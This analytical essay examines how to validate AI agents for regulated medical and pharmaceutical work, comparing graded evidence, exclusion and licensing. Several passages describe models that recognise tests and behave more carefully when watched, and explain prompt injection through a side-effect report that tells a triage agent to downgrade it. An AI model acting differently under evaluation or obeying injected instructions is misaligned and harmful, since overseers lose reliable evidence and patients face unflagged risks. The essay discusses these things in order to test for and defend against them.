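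By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. It has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

The two figures for Opus 4.5 suggest that compounding explains only part of the unreliability. If the agent had the same chance of failing in every minute of human task time, a 50 per cent horizon of 289 minutes would imply an 80 per cent horizon of about 93 minutes:

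289 × ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 93

The reported figure is less than a third of that. The agent must therefore fail a fair number of short tasks for reasons largely unrelated to their length.

Neither horizon comes close to the 99.8 per cent reliability that the renewal agent needs. Extending a curve of METR's type through the two Opus 4.5 figures to 99.8 per cent gives a task that would take a person less than a second. This shows that the curve shouldn't be extended that far, not that the model can do nothing reliably. METR doesn't publish a horizon even for 99 per cent, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

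The horizons are also uncertain at both ends of the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. The 27-minute horizon lies in that range, so a small change in the success rate could change it a lot. At the other end, METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more but had measured human times for only five of them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but also found that their doubling rate changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation. METR's results are therefore good evidence that agents are improving fast, but they can't show that an agent meets a threshold,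 so a company has to test the agent on the job it will do.

### Whether agents behave at work as they do in tests

METR's standard tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most real work lacks. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

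*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The benchmark estimates of how long a task AI can complete with 80 per cent success are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A benchmark estimate of eight hours would correspond to about 15 minutes of real research work by the OpenAI ratio. Naam converted a general index of model capability into the benchmark estimates, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

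The newest models also show a gap between test results and performance at work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks and that none met its standard for employees, though two of them lead Epoch's capability index. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Training works best where software can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, so weaker judgement on open-ended work isn't surprising. The gap is probably smaller for renewing prescriptions or triaging reports, which are more structured than research.

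A company can largely repair this mismatch by testing the agent on real cases from the job, for instance through shadow deployment.

Even if test cases matched real ones in every way that affects their difficulty, an agent might still behave differently in tests than at work. AI developers and outside evaluators have found that language models can sometimes recognise a test, and that some models behave differently when they do. Invented names or a suspiciously neat situation may be enough of a clue. This can happen without any intention to deceive, since a model that met many test-like exercises in training may have learned to be more careful with them.

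If an agent makes fewer errors when it thinks it is being tested, its error rate could be much lower in tests than at work. Suppose an agent makes errors in 0.1 per cent of the cases it takes for tests and 1 per cent of all others. If it recognises 80 per cent of test cases and mistakes 5 per cent of real cases for tests, its error rate will be 0.28 per cent in tests and about 0.96 per cent at work.

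error rate in testing = 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.28%

error rate at work = 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 1% ≈ 0.96%

The agent would make more than three times as many errors at work as in the test. Running more trials would make the company more certain of the test's error rate, but that rate would still be too low.

Whether an agent suspects a test matters more when the test measures restraint than when it measures ability. An agent that can't decipher a misspelled drug name will probably fail whether or not it suspects a test. But if a tester plants typing errors in an obviously fake copy of the safety database, the triage agent may leave them alone and then try to correct real ones at work.

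One way to check whether an agent recognizes tests is to mix test cases with real ones and ask it to tell them apart. If it does no better than chance, recognition is a less likely explanation for a good result, though the check can't rule it out. Shadow deployment also helps because the cases are real, but the agent may notice that its actions have no effect.

The company therefore needs to keep monitoring the agent at work. If the permission system blocked a forbidden action in 1 of every 1,000 test runs but does so in 1 of every 100 runs at work, the company should stop relying on the test.

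### Hostile instructions

The calculations so far treat errors as accidents, but people can also cause them on purpose. FDA's 2025 draft leaves out cybersecurity. This matters little for the camera that inspects vials, since nobody is likely to write on a vial to fool it. It matters more for agents, because they read emails, web pages and documents written by strangers. An attacker can hide instructions in this text, a technique known as prompt injection. For example, the triage agent might receive a side-effect report that contains an instruction to put the report in the routine queue.

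Bousetouane (2026) explains in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* that this is hard to prevent because a language model processes its operator's instructions and a stranger's text through the same mechanism. Developers can reduce the risk by labeling the stranger's text as data and telling the model not to obey it, but the text can still influence what the model does.

A low error rate on ordinary cases is poor protection against attacks, because an attacker doesn't choose cases at random. Suppose one phrasing in 10,000 makes the agent do something harmful. The agent would have an 86 per cent chance of completing 1,497 random trials without doing it, but an attacker who finds the phrasing once can put it in every message. The reliability scores from Rabanser and colleagues cover natural variation and technical faults, but not attacks.

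Companies should still have people try to attack the agent, since each successful attack reveals a weakness they can fix. But if 1,000 attempts all fail, the company can't conclude that fewer than 0.3 per cent of future attacks will work. The testers' attempts aren't a random sample of what attackers will try, and attackers learn from their failures.

The company should therefore deal with hostile instructions mainly by changing the system's design. It should assume that an attack will eventually succeed and limit what a compromised agent can do. The triage agent has few permissions, so an attacker could delay an urgent report but couldn't make the agent send out patients' details. The agent has a rule to stop when a report contains instructions aimed at it, but the company shouldn't count on this rule, since it works only if the agent recognises the attack.

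A general assistant that reads strangers' emails, has access to private files and can write to anyone has no such limits. The company would have to remove one of these three permissions or have a person approve what the agent sends. Monitoring can reveal an attack in progress, but it can't recover a file that has already leaked.

### When the model, tools or instructions change

An agent that passed every test in March may be a different system by June, because the vendor may have replaced the language model, the database may have a new format, or somebody may have added a line to the instructions.

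FDA expects companies to monitor and retest a model after release as part of what it calls life cycle maintenance, the management of deliberate and accidental changes to the model. The company should have a plan that sets out its performance measures, how often it will check the model and what will trigger a retest. Higher-risk models should have a more detailed plan and closer oversight.

FDA explains this mainly through drug manufacturing. The manufacturer keeps the plan in its quality system, where inspectors can review it, and summarises it in the marketing application if the model is specific to one product or process. It can also agree some changes with FDA in advance under ICH Q12, an international guideline. The manufacturer proposes which features of the model should count as "established conditions", meaning that it has to manage changes to them under an agreed plan. FDA can comment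 on the plan and settle which changes the manufacturer may make without a prior submission. For example, the maker of Drug B might agree with FDA that it can retrain its camera system on images of a new vial shape, provided the system passes a specified test.

A plan of this kind would suit agents well. The table gives an example for the triage agent. All the details are hypothetical.

| Change | What the company does before the agent resumes work |
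|---|---|
| Somebody rewords the instructions | Reruns 300 stored reports |
| The safety database renames a field | Reruns 300 stored reports and checks each type of search |
| The vendor replaces the language model | Repeats the full test on new reports |
| The company adds a fourth tablet | Tests the agent on reports about that tablet |
| The company adds a tool | Rewrites the context of use, rates the risk again and repeats the full test |

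A change of a few words may be reason enough to rerun 300 reports. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models were sensitive to rewording that left the meaning of a request unchanged, though most handled new data formats and renamed fields well. They reworded the tasks and not the agent's standing instructions, so the result is only indirect evidence about rewording instructions. Even so, a company shouldn't assume that rewording is safer than a technical change.

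Bousetouane's study, published in July 2026, tested larger changes to an agent's context, which is everything the model receives while it works, including instructions, tool descriptions and retrieved documents. The model stayed the same while the context varied across three levels. The "poor" version described the agent's role vaguely and gave little guidance on tools. The "structured" version added clear limits, better tool descriptions and reliable source material. The "hardened" version added stronger safeguards, such as asking for confirmation before changing data.

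Agents behaved better when they had better context. Those with better source material were less likely to make things up, for instance, and those with stronger safeguards were harder to manipulate. The weakest context could be the cheapest to run but produce the most dangerous behaviour. Bousetouane works for the company that makes the scoring tool, so it has an interest in showing that context scores matter. Each level of context also changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change produced which improvement. The broader finding is still plausible, and it means that a vendor's test of the language model can't replace a test of the finished agent.

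A quick retest is better at catching large increases in the error rate than small ones. Suppose the company reruns 300 stored reports after each change and keeps the agent switched off if it makes three or more errors. This rule will catch a rise in the error rate from 0.2 to 2 per cent 94 per cent of the time, but a rise to 0.4 per cent only 12 per cent of the time. The company can do better by comparing the agent's new answers with its old ones and reviewing every report on which they differ. It should also replace some of the stored reports regularly, because if staff keep adjusting the agent until it passes the same 300, it will do well on those reports but not necessarily on others.

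All of this assumes that the company knows about the change, but a vendor may update a hosted model without telling its customers. The company can ask for a fixed version, though vendors eventually retire old versions. It can also run the agent on a few stored reports every morning and investigate if the answers suddenly shift. The company therefore needs to retest after known changes and keep monitoring for unknown ones. If it can do neither, it shouldn't treat last year's result as current.

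### Testing the parts and the whole

Because an agent consists of a language model, tools and other software, a company might hope to test each part once and combine the results. Engineers face the same question with simulated clinical trials, in which virtual patients receive a virtual device. Aycock, Battisti and colleagues (2024), in *Toward trustworthy medical device in silico clinical trials*, divide such a trial into six submodels:

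1. The device.
2. The patient's body.
3. The device and the body together.
4. The group of virtual patients.
5. The clinician's decisions.
6. The link between physical results, such as stress on tissue, and outcomes that matter to patients, such as pain or death.

They propose gathering evidence for each submodel separately before testing the whole, because a wrong result from one submodel can spoil the entire trial and because a simulation can give the right answer for the wrong reasons. If the device model overestimates the force on an artery and the patient model overestimates how much force the artery can take, the two errors may cancel out in one group of patients but not in the next.

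Aycock and colleagues also warn that accurate models of the device and the body don't guarantee an accurate model of the two together, because their interaction can introduce new errors. For example, an implant may rub against tissue, and the friction may be hard to measure. The trial's result will also be wrong if the simulated surgeon places the implant where no real surgeon would, even if all the physics is right.

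Agents have the same weakness. Suppose one component of the triage agent extracts the facts from a report and another rates how serious they are. The rating component is right 99 per cent of the time when tested alone on input prepared by people. At work, the extraction component leaves out an important detail in 5 per cent of reports, and the rating component is right on only 60 per cent of those.

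0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 60% ≈ 97%

The rating component's error rate has risen from roughly 1 to 3 per cent, although the component has not changed. Its test was sound, but the test input was cleaner than what the component receives at work. Bousetouane describes a similar risk in systems of several agents, where one agent may leave a critical warning out of a document summary that another agent then acts on.

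The parts of an agent are also harder to separate than those of a simulated trial. The same language model may extract the facts, rate them and choose which message to send, so a change meant to improve one task can affect the others. A company can reduce this problem, for instance by requiring the first component to fill in a fixed form and using ordinary software to reject any form with an empty field.

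Testing parts separately is most useful for safeguards that don't depend on the language model, such as a program that blocks deletions. The company can check these safeguards directly with planted errors. For the rest of the agent, separate tests mainly help find the cause of a failure in a complete run.

Aycock and colleagues say that, depending on the model risk, engineers who have rigorously validated every submodel may be able to skip rigorous validation of the whole simulated trial. Skipping it makes sense when validating the whole trial requires a new study in patients, which is slow and expensive. It is much harder to justify for an agent that a company can test on a thousand old reports in an afternoon.

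## Graded evidence, exclusion or licensing for agents

Regulators and researchers disagree about whether risk-based credibility assessment should govern AI agents. Some would keep the method and grade more kinds of evidence, including proof that the agent stays within its limits. The EU's draft rules for medicine manufacturing would exclude language models from critical uses, however well they perform in tests. FDA's device centre is considering an approach closer to how doctors qualify, with exams followed by checks in realistic practice. A company that can run its agent on a thousand old cases in an afternoon has good reason to keep using risk-based credibility assessment.

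### Grading the controls around an agent

Supporters of graded evidence accept the method's main premise, that a system needs more evidence when its mistakes would do more harm. They add that a low error rate isn't enough for a system that acts. An agent can pay the right invoice without having the authority to pay it, and a test that checks only whether the invoice was paid would count this as a success.

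In *CAGE-1*, Sure (2026) proposes giving agents that work inside companies a level from 0 to 4 on each of 12 dimensions. These include whether the agent acts under the right person's authority, whether its sources are current, whether its tool calls are safe and whether somebody can reconstruct what it did. The table applies the levels to a rule that payments above $50,000 need a second approval.

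| Level | What it would mean for the payment rule |
|---|---|
| 0: uncontrolled | Nobody has set a limit, or nobody knows whether one exists |
| 1: manual | A manager looks through the payments by hand |
| 2: defined | The company has a written policy, but its software doesn't apply it consistently |
| 3: enforced | The payment system refuses large payments without approval |
| 4: assured | The system also monitors refusals and keeps records that let an auditor replay each decision |

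An agent should reach level 3 or 4 on its high-risk dimensions before it is deployed. Much weaker evidence is enough for an agent that only summarises public help pages.

Sure's main example is a finance agent that receives a request to pay a vendor $75,000. The employee is allowed to create payment requests, but nobody has given the second approval. The agent can prepare the payment, but the system has to hold it, record why, and show that the same request goes through once an approver agrees. Sure calls this ability to prove control before an action takes effect "Prebind Assurance". A log can only show an unapproved payment after it has been made. A check before the deletion would have helped PocketOS.

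CAGE-1 is a proposal that still needs a trial. In the finance example, six of seven dimensions rise from level 1 or 2 to level 4 after the company adds the controls. The scenario is illustrative, so the scores only show what the framework requires. Sure suggests trying it on three to five agents whose mistakes would differ in seriousness.

More seriously, none of the levels limits how often the agent may be wrong. A renewal agent could have level 4 controls throughout and still approve one unsuitable prescription in fifty. The pharmacy's system might block doses above a limit, but it would let through an ordinary dose of a drug the patient should have stopped taking. A company would therefore also need to set a maximum error rate.

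### AgentStripes and agreement between judges

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) grades one released version of an agent from 0 to 7 "stripes". It checks 40 capabilities, such as whether a run can continue without limit, and rates each from 0 to 3. It records the strength of the evidence separately, on a scale from documentation to independent testing. For the same capability, an outside tester's observation that the agent stops at its step limit is much stronger evidence than a mention of the limit in the agent's manual.

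The ratings feed into a score weighted by severity, and an agent gets one stripe for every 12.5 points. It also has to meet minimum requirements at each level. A score of 60 is enough for four stripes, but the agent gets no more than two unless somebody has demonstrated its safety behaviours in actual runs. These minimums prevent good scores elsewhere from hiding one serious problem, as they can in an average like AURA's.

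Naik and colleagues applied the model to 30 public agent projects. They used only the projects' code and documentation, so no project could earn more than two stripes. Language models rated the projects, and fixed rules turned the ratings into levels. Seventeen projects earned one stripe and one earned two. The other 12 got no level because the language models had not seen the files they needed.

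The researchers then repeated the judging. With the same evidence, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same. When they changed the evidence shown to the judges, only 11 of 22 did. Even the first figure is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all the results fell into two groups. If judges had picked results at random in the proportions above, counting "no level" as a result, they would have agreed about 48 per cent of the time:

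(12/30)² + (17/30)² + (1/30)² ≈ 48 per cent

Agreement of 11 in 22 is hardly better than that, though the 22 projects may have had a different mix of results. So the outcome depended more on which files the judges saw than on whether they were consistent. If a scheme lets a company assemble its own evidence, the company could choose the files that make its agent look best. A regulator could reduce this problem by fixing the list of files in advance.

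AgentStripes, unlike CAGE-1, has had a first application, but it is far from validated. Naik and colleagues revised the rules after seeing early results and have not yet calibrated the settings. The judges were all models from one family, so they may make the same mistakes. Nobody has shown that agents with more stripes cause less harm.

Naik and colleagues also describe CLEAR, a scheme that combines cost, speed, effectiveness, assurance and reliability in one score. That score had a correlation of 0.83 with the judgments of 15 people who lead deployments at companies about how ready the agents were, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone. Broader evidence therefore seems to match expert opinion better, but the experts could be wrong about which agents are safe.

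### Starting from what an agent can do

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) sets out the Agentic Risk and Capability framework, which grades controls according to an agent's capabilities, such as running code, making payments or sending official letters. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency.

They prefer capabilities to tools because several search services do similar things, while a single connection to a code repository can let an agent read code and change it. For each capability, a company considers how the agent might fail by itself, how an outsider might manipulate it, and how one of its tools might break. The company enters the resulting harms in a risk register and matches each with controls, the most basic of which are compulsory. For a renewal agent, one entry might be that a patient sends an altered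 photograph of a prescription label.

This is a practical way to find harms outside the question of interest, which the original method tends to miss. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping a risk in the register only if research or real cases support it. That makes the register manageable, but a company with a new kind of agent may leave out a harm because nobody has reported it yet. They back each risk in their draft register with an example or a study, which is evidence that the risk is real but not that the recommended control reduces it. They expect significant risk to remain even after a company adds several controls.

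Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a broader *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The voluntary framework advises organisations to limit an agent's access and autonomy from the start, make particular people accountable for it, add technical controls and help users understand their own responsibilities. This advice does not specify how many test cases are enough.

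MLCommons (2025), an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, has drawn up a scale in which each level adds a principle. An agent at level R1 can do the task. At R2 it also stays within its assigned work, and at R3 it also protects confidential data, stays under the user's control and copes with unusual circumstances. Naik and colleagues describe the scale as a prototype that grades a product separately for each task it supports. Each task therefore resembles a context of use, and an agent could reach R3 for booking meetings but only R1 for paying bills.

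### Keeping systems out of critical uses

The case for exclusion is that more testing won't help if a system can't supply the kind of evidence a critical use requires, and that a clear prohibition is easier to enforce than a threshold each company calculates for itself.

The EU's draft Annex 22, a proposed addition to its manufacturing rules for medicines, takes this approach. Under the consultation text of July 2025, companies should use only static, deterministic AI models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. A static model doesn't learn during use, and a deterministic one always gives the same output for the same input. Under the draft, this requirement excludes generative AI and large language models from critical applications. Companies may use them for non-critical work if a qualified person is responsible for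 checking that the outputs are suitable.

The draft offers little argument beyond these two properties, but the reasoning is easy to reconstruct. A factory validates a system so that it can expect it to keep behaving the same way. This is a good reason to exclude a model that keeps learning, since after its first update it is no longer the system that passed the test.

The case for excluding a model because its outputs vary is weaker. A deterministic camera system that misreads one type of vial will misread it every time. Inconsistent errors also count, like any others, when a model is tested on new cases. The distinction between deterministic and variable models also depends partly on engineering details, because the same language model may give identical answers on one computer and slightly different ones on another.

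Leaving a system outside a document's scope is much milder than barring it. US banking regulators' 2026 guidance on model risk leaves out generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly. Banks can still use agents, but the guidance doesn't explain how to validate them. The draft Annex 22 goes further. It leaves language models out of its testing rules and also tells companies not to use them for critical work.

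One objection to exclusion is that it applies even when the alternative performs worse. Suppose trained inspectors miss 3 of every 100 faulty vials, and thorough tests show that a generative system misses 1. A factory that had to keep the inspectors would let three times as many faulty vials through. Exclusion can also tempt companies to relabel critical uses as non-critical. A manufacturer might use an agent to draft reports on failed batches and call this use non-critical because a manager signs every report, even if the manager catches few of the agent's errors.

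The argument for exclusion is much stronger when no feasible test could show that a system is safe enough. The database agent with no safeguards needed about 300,000 error-free trials, which its company could not realistically run. Even Sure, whose framework is otherwise about grading, thinks that companies should never delegate some actions to agents. But in the database case the exclusion follows from a calculation, and the company can lift it by adding an undo period and a program that blocks mistaken changes. The exclusion in the draft Annex 22 would stay in place whatever safeguards a company added.

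### Licensing agents as doctors

Supporters of licensing think some systems do work that is too open-ended to test use by use. Examiners test a doctor on only a sample of the combinations of illnesses they will meet, infer general competence from it, and then let the doctor practise under supervision. Innolitics names three papers that FDA draws on for this idea: Freyer and colleagues (2025) in *Nature Medicine*, Patel and Blumenthal (2026) in *JAMA Health Forum*, and Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026) in *JAMA*, who present a framework for licensing.

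Two recent studies conclude that generative AI is too broad, adaptive and opaque for current medical device rules, according to FDA's summary, quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. They propose replacing those rules with a system based on medical training, licensing exams, supervised practice, periodic re-evaluation and public reporting. An agent that renews prescriptions, for example, might take an exam on medicines and patient safety, work for some months with doctors approving its decisions, retake the exam at intervals, and have its error rates published for patients to see.

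The proposal depends on exam results that are informative about cases outside the exam, supervisors who notice what the exam missed, and an authority that can withdraw the licence.

FDA has taken up only part of this. It describes its approach as inspired "at a high level" by how physicians train, with benchmarking outside the clinic followed by clinical confirmation. It has not proposed giving agents anything like a medical licence.

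### Ten benchmark elements

FDA's August 2026 discussion paper lists ten elements for benchmarking. A company would choose the relevant ones based on its product's intended use and risk. The table follows Innolitics' account and adds a hypothetical test of a renewal agent for each element.

| Element | A test for a renewal agent |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies and escalating | Halfway through, the patient mentions chest pain. |
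| Staying within scope | The patient pleads for a strong painkiller that the agent may not prescribe. |
| Expressing uncertainty and deferring to clinicians | Two current guidelines disagree about whether to continue the drug. |
| Clinical knowledge | The patient has started a medicine that interacts with the old one. |
| Gathering and analysing information | The patient is pregnant but mentions it only if asked. |
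| Handling quantities | The patient gives a weight in pounds where the form expects kilograms. |
| Communication | The patient reads poorly and misunderstands a question. |
| Robustness and reproducibility | The same request arrives in five different wordings. |
| Performance across groups | Patients with different accents make the same request by phone. |
| Agentic competence | The prescription database returns an error just before the agent would send the renewal. |

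The last element covers planning within safe limits, noticing when a tool has failed, and stopping for a person before an irreversible action. It is the only element specific to agents, even though a renewal agent spends much of each run searching records and calling tools. If FDA or a company averaged the ten results, an agent that ignored database errors could still score above 90 per cent. A minimum score for each element would prevent this.

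But separate minimums make a good agent more likely to fail. If an agent has a 95 per cent chance of passing each element and the results are independent, it has a 60 per cent chance of passing all ten. To reduce that risk, the company would need larger tests for each element, so the cost of the exam would grow faster than the number of elements.

FDA would expect companies to fix their methods and pass marks in advance, and to use graders who are independent of both the company and the model's developer. A language model could be a grader if it met the same independence condition. The AgentStripes results are a reason for caution, since they show how much a language model's grades can depend on what it is shown. Innolitics suggests checking the automated grader against cases that people have also graded, which is sensible, although Innolitics sells this kind of work.

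A language model may have seen a public benchmark's questions during training, the best models may all score close to full marks, and the cases may not resemble real patients. According to Arnold & Porter, FDA is considering whether independent third parties could run the benchmarks and maintain the test data. If a third party kept the questions private, it would be harder for a developer to train a model specifically for the benchmark.

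### Five kinds of clinical confirmation

Because a benchmark may not show how a product performs in real care, FDA adds a stage of clinical confirmation. Innolitics lists five approaches, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients:

1. **Retrospective evaluation.** The agent processes real requests from the past.
2. **Shadow deployment.** It processes current requests, but nobody acts on its decisions.
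3. **Standardised patients.** Trained actors play patients and talk to the agent.
4. **Clinician adjudication.** Doctors judge how the agent handled real cases.
5. **Prospective study.** The agent takes part in the care of new patients under a study plan, possibly a randomised one.

A company with a low-risk product could stop early in the list, and not every product would need a prospective study.

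Actors can test whether an agent asks the questions it needs to, which old records can't. In a stored conversation, the patient answered whatever a doctor asked at the time. An actor can keep quiet about a new medicine unless the agent asks, and a renewal agent could go wrong by not asking. But measuring rare errors takes many conversations, and at 15 minutes each, 1,497 of them would take about 374 hours of acting.

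When a case has no single correct answer, FDA suggests comparing the product with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or a "median clinician". These standards can conflict with an error threshold. If the median doctor makes a mistake in 1 per cent of renewals, an agent that matches this doctor would pass the comparison, but its error rate would be five times the 0.2 per cent maximum in the earlier example. The company should say which standard it is using.

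### Whether an exam predicts practice

Doctors' exam results partly predict their performance in practice. Norcini and colleagues (2014) studied hospital patients in Pennsylvania whose doctors had trained abroad. Patients were less likely to die if their doctor had scored higher on a US licensing exam.

The exam works partly because human abilities tend to go together. A doctor who knows which drugs interact can almost certainly tell that two records belong to different people, so examiners hardly need to test the second skill. An agent may have the first skill without the second, and an exam designed around doctors' mistakes could easily miss this.

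Suppose an agent gets 0.1 per cent of ordinary cases wrong, and half of the cases in which records contradict each other. Suppose also that such contradictions occur in 1 of every 100 exam questions but in 1 of every 10 real renewals.

error rate in the exam = 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 50% ≈ 0.6%

error rate at work = 0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 50% ≈ 5.1%

A doctor who does as well as the agent on ordinary cases but gets only 2 per cent of the contradictory ones wrong would have error rates of about 0.1 per cent in the exam and 0.3 per cent at work. The exam therefore predicts the doctor's performance at work fairly well but the agent's very poorly. The examiners could fix this by matching the exam to the job, but they would first have to know where the agent is weak.

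Brookings' *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* also argues that benchmarks can't replace assessment in real settings, because agents keep interacting with users and their surroundings. It recommends controlled pilots, adversarial testing and monitored trials. FDA's clinical confirmation provides some of this assessment, so the objection applies mainly to a licence based on the exam alone.

No doctor could sit a licensing exam of 10,000 cases, but an agent can do so overnight, and the result applies to every copy of the same version. An exam for agents could cover rare combinations of drugs that an exam for doctors has to leave out. But the more closely its cases match one job, the more the licensing exam becomes an ordinary test for one context of use.

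Supervised practice carries over less well to agents. A young doctor usually remembers a serious mistake, but an agent may repeat it in the next conversation unless its developer changes something, which makes the agent a different candidate for licensing.

### Responses to FDA's paper

FDA's consultation closed on 19 October 2026. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, health care providers and device companies took part.

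In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports FDA's grid of activity and consequence but rejects the language of competence, since a general label could suggest human-like ability. It wants companies to show how well a product does specified tasks under specified conditions, so in effect it prefers graded evidence to licensing.

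The Chamber also warns about sharp boundaries on the grid. If a small change in wording moved a product into a far more demanding category, companies would design around the boundary rather than the risk. It asks for clear criteria and worked examples. Its members include device makers and model developers, who would gain from lighter rules, but that doesn't make its point about boundaries less valid.

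The Chamber also suggests that the consequence rating reflect whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it. A company that followed FDA's 2025 draft as well could then count the same reviewer twice.

According to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026), provider groups want FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. Doctors have an obvious interest in avoiding liability, but the argument does show a weakness in the analogy with licensing. Unlike a doctor who harms patients, an agent has no career to lose, so any penalty has to fall on a person or a company. The AMA, which represents American doctors, has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation, but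 this position is general enough to fit almost any of these schemes.

Patients' priorities were clearer in an earlier FDA consultation about monitoring AI devices in use. According to MedTech Dive, patients wanted stronger reporting after release, while device companies asked FDA to rely on its existing rules. Publishing an agent's error rates, as described in the licensing proposals, would partly meet the patients' request.

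In the blog post *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices*, autism advocate Ruttenberg (2026) objects that FDA's paper never mentions neurodivergent users. This gap would be fairly easy to close, because FDA already has an element for performance across groups, and a company could add neurodivergent patients to its tests without changing the rest of the framework. A patient who takes questions literally, for example, might answer "no" when a renewal agent asks about problems, then report three side effects when it names them one by one.

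Industry and doctors had also disagreed before the paper came out. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that the device makers' association AdvaMed thought FDA's existing powers were enough, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its review pathways.

FDA may lack the power to adopt a licensing system. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. In the United States, FDA reviews devices and the states license doctors, so an agent that did a doctor's work could fall under both or neither. FDA states that its paper doesn't address whether the approaches fit within its current powers.

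### One renewal agent under each approach

The table compares what each approach would require of the renewal agent with a 0.2 per cent maximum error rate. Draft Annex 22 covers factories, not prescribing, so the exclusion column applies its principle by analogy.

| | Graded evidence | Exclusion | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What somebody must define first | The drugs, patients, permissions and reviews for this agent | Whether renewing a prescription is a critical use | The skills that anyone renewing prescriptions needs |
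| Main evidence | 1,497 new cases without an error, plus tests of each safeguard | Validation of the fixed rules that decide instead of the language model | Benchmarks on the relevant elements, then clinical confirmation |
| What doctors do | Review as many renewals as the evidence requires | Make every decision, or write the fixed rules | Grade the exam and supervise early practice |
| If the vendor replaces the model | The company repeats the full test | The fixed rules stay valid | The agent resits the exam |
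| If the company adds a drug | It tests the agent on that drug | Doctors write and validate a new rule | Possibly nothing, if the licence covers the drug |

Under exclusion, the company could still use a language model to talk to patients, much as UpDoc separates its conversation from its dosing rule. This doesn't remove the need for an error threshold. Suppose the model fails to record a newly started medicine in 1 of every 100 conversations, and the medicine makes the renewal unsafe in a fifth of those cases. Even if the fixed rules are perfect, 0.2 per cent of renewals will be wrong, which is the entire error rate allowed.

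Graded evidence and licensing differ most when the company adds a drug. A licence would let the agent handle requests for the drug at once, as a doctor may prescribe a newly approved medicine without taking another exam. Under graded evidence, the company would first test the agent on requests for that drug. If the agent made no errors in 299 new cases, the company could put its error rate for the drug below 1 per cent. If the agent repeatedly did as well on newly added drugs as on those in its original test, that would be evidence of general competence, and the company could justify testing the next drug less.
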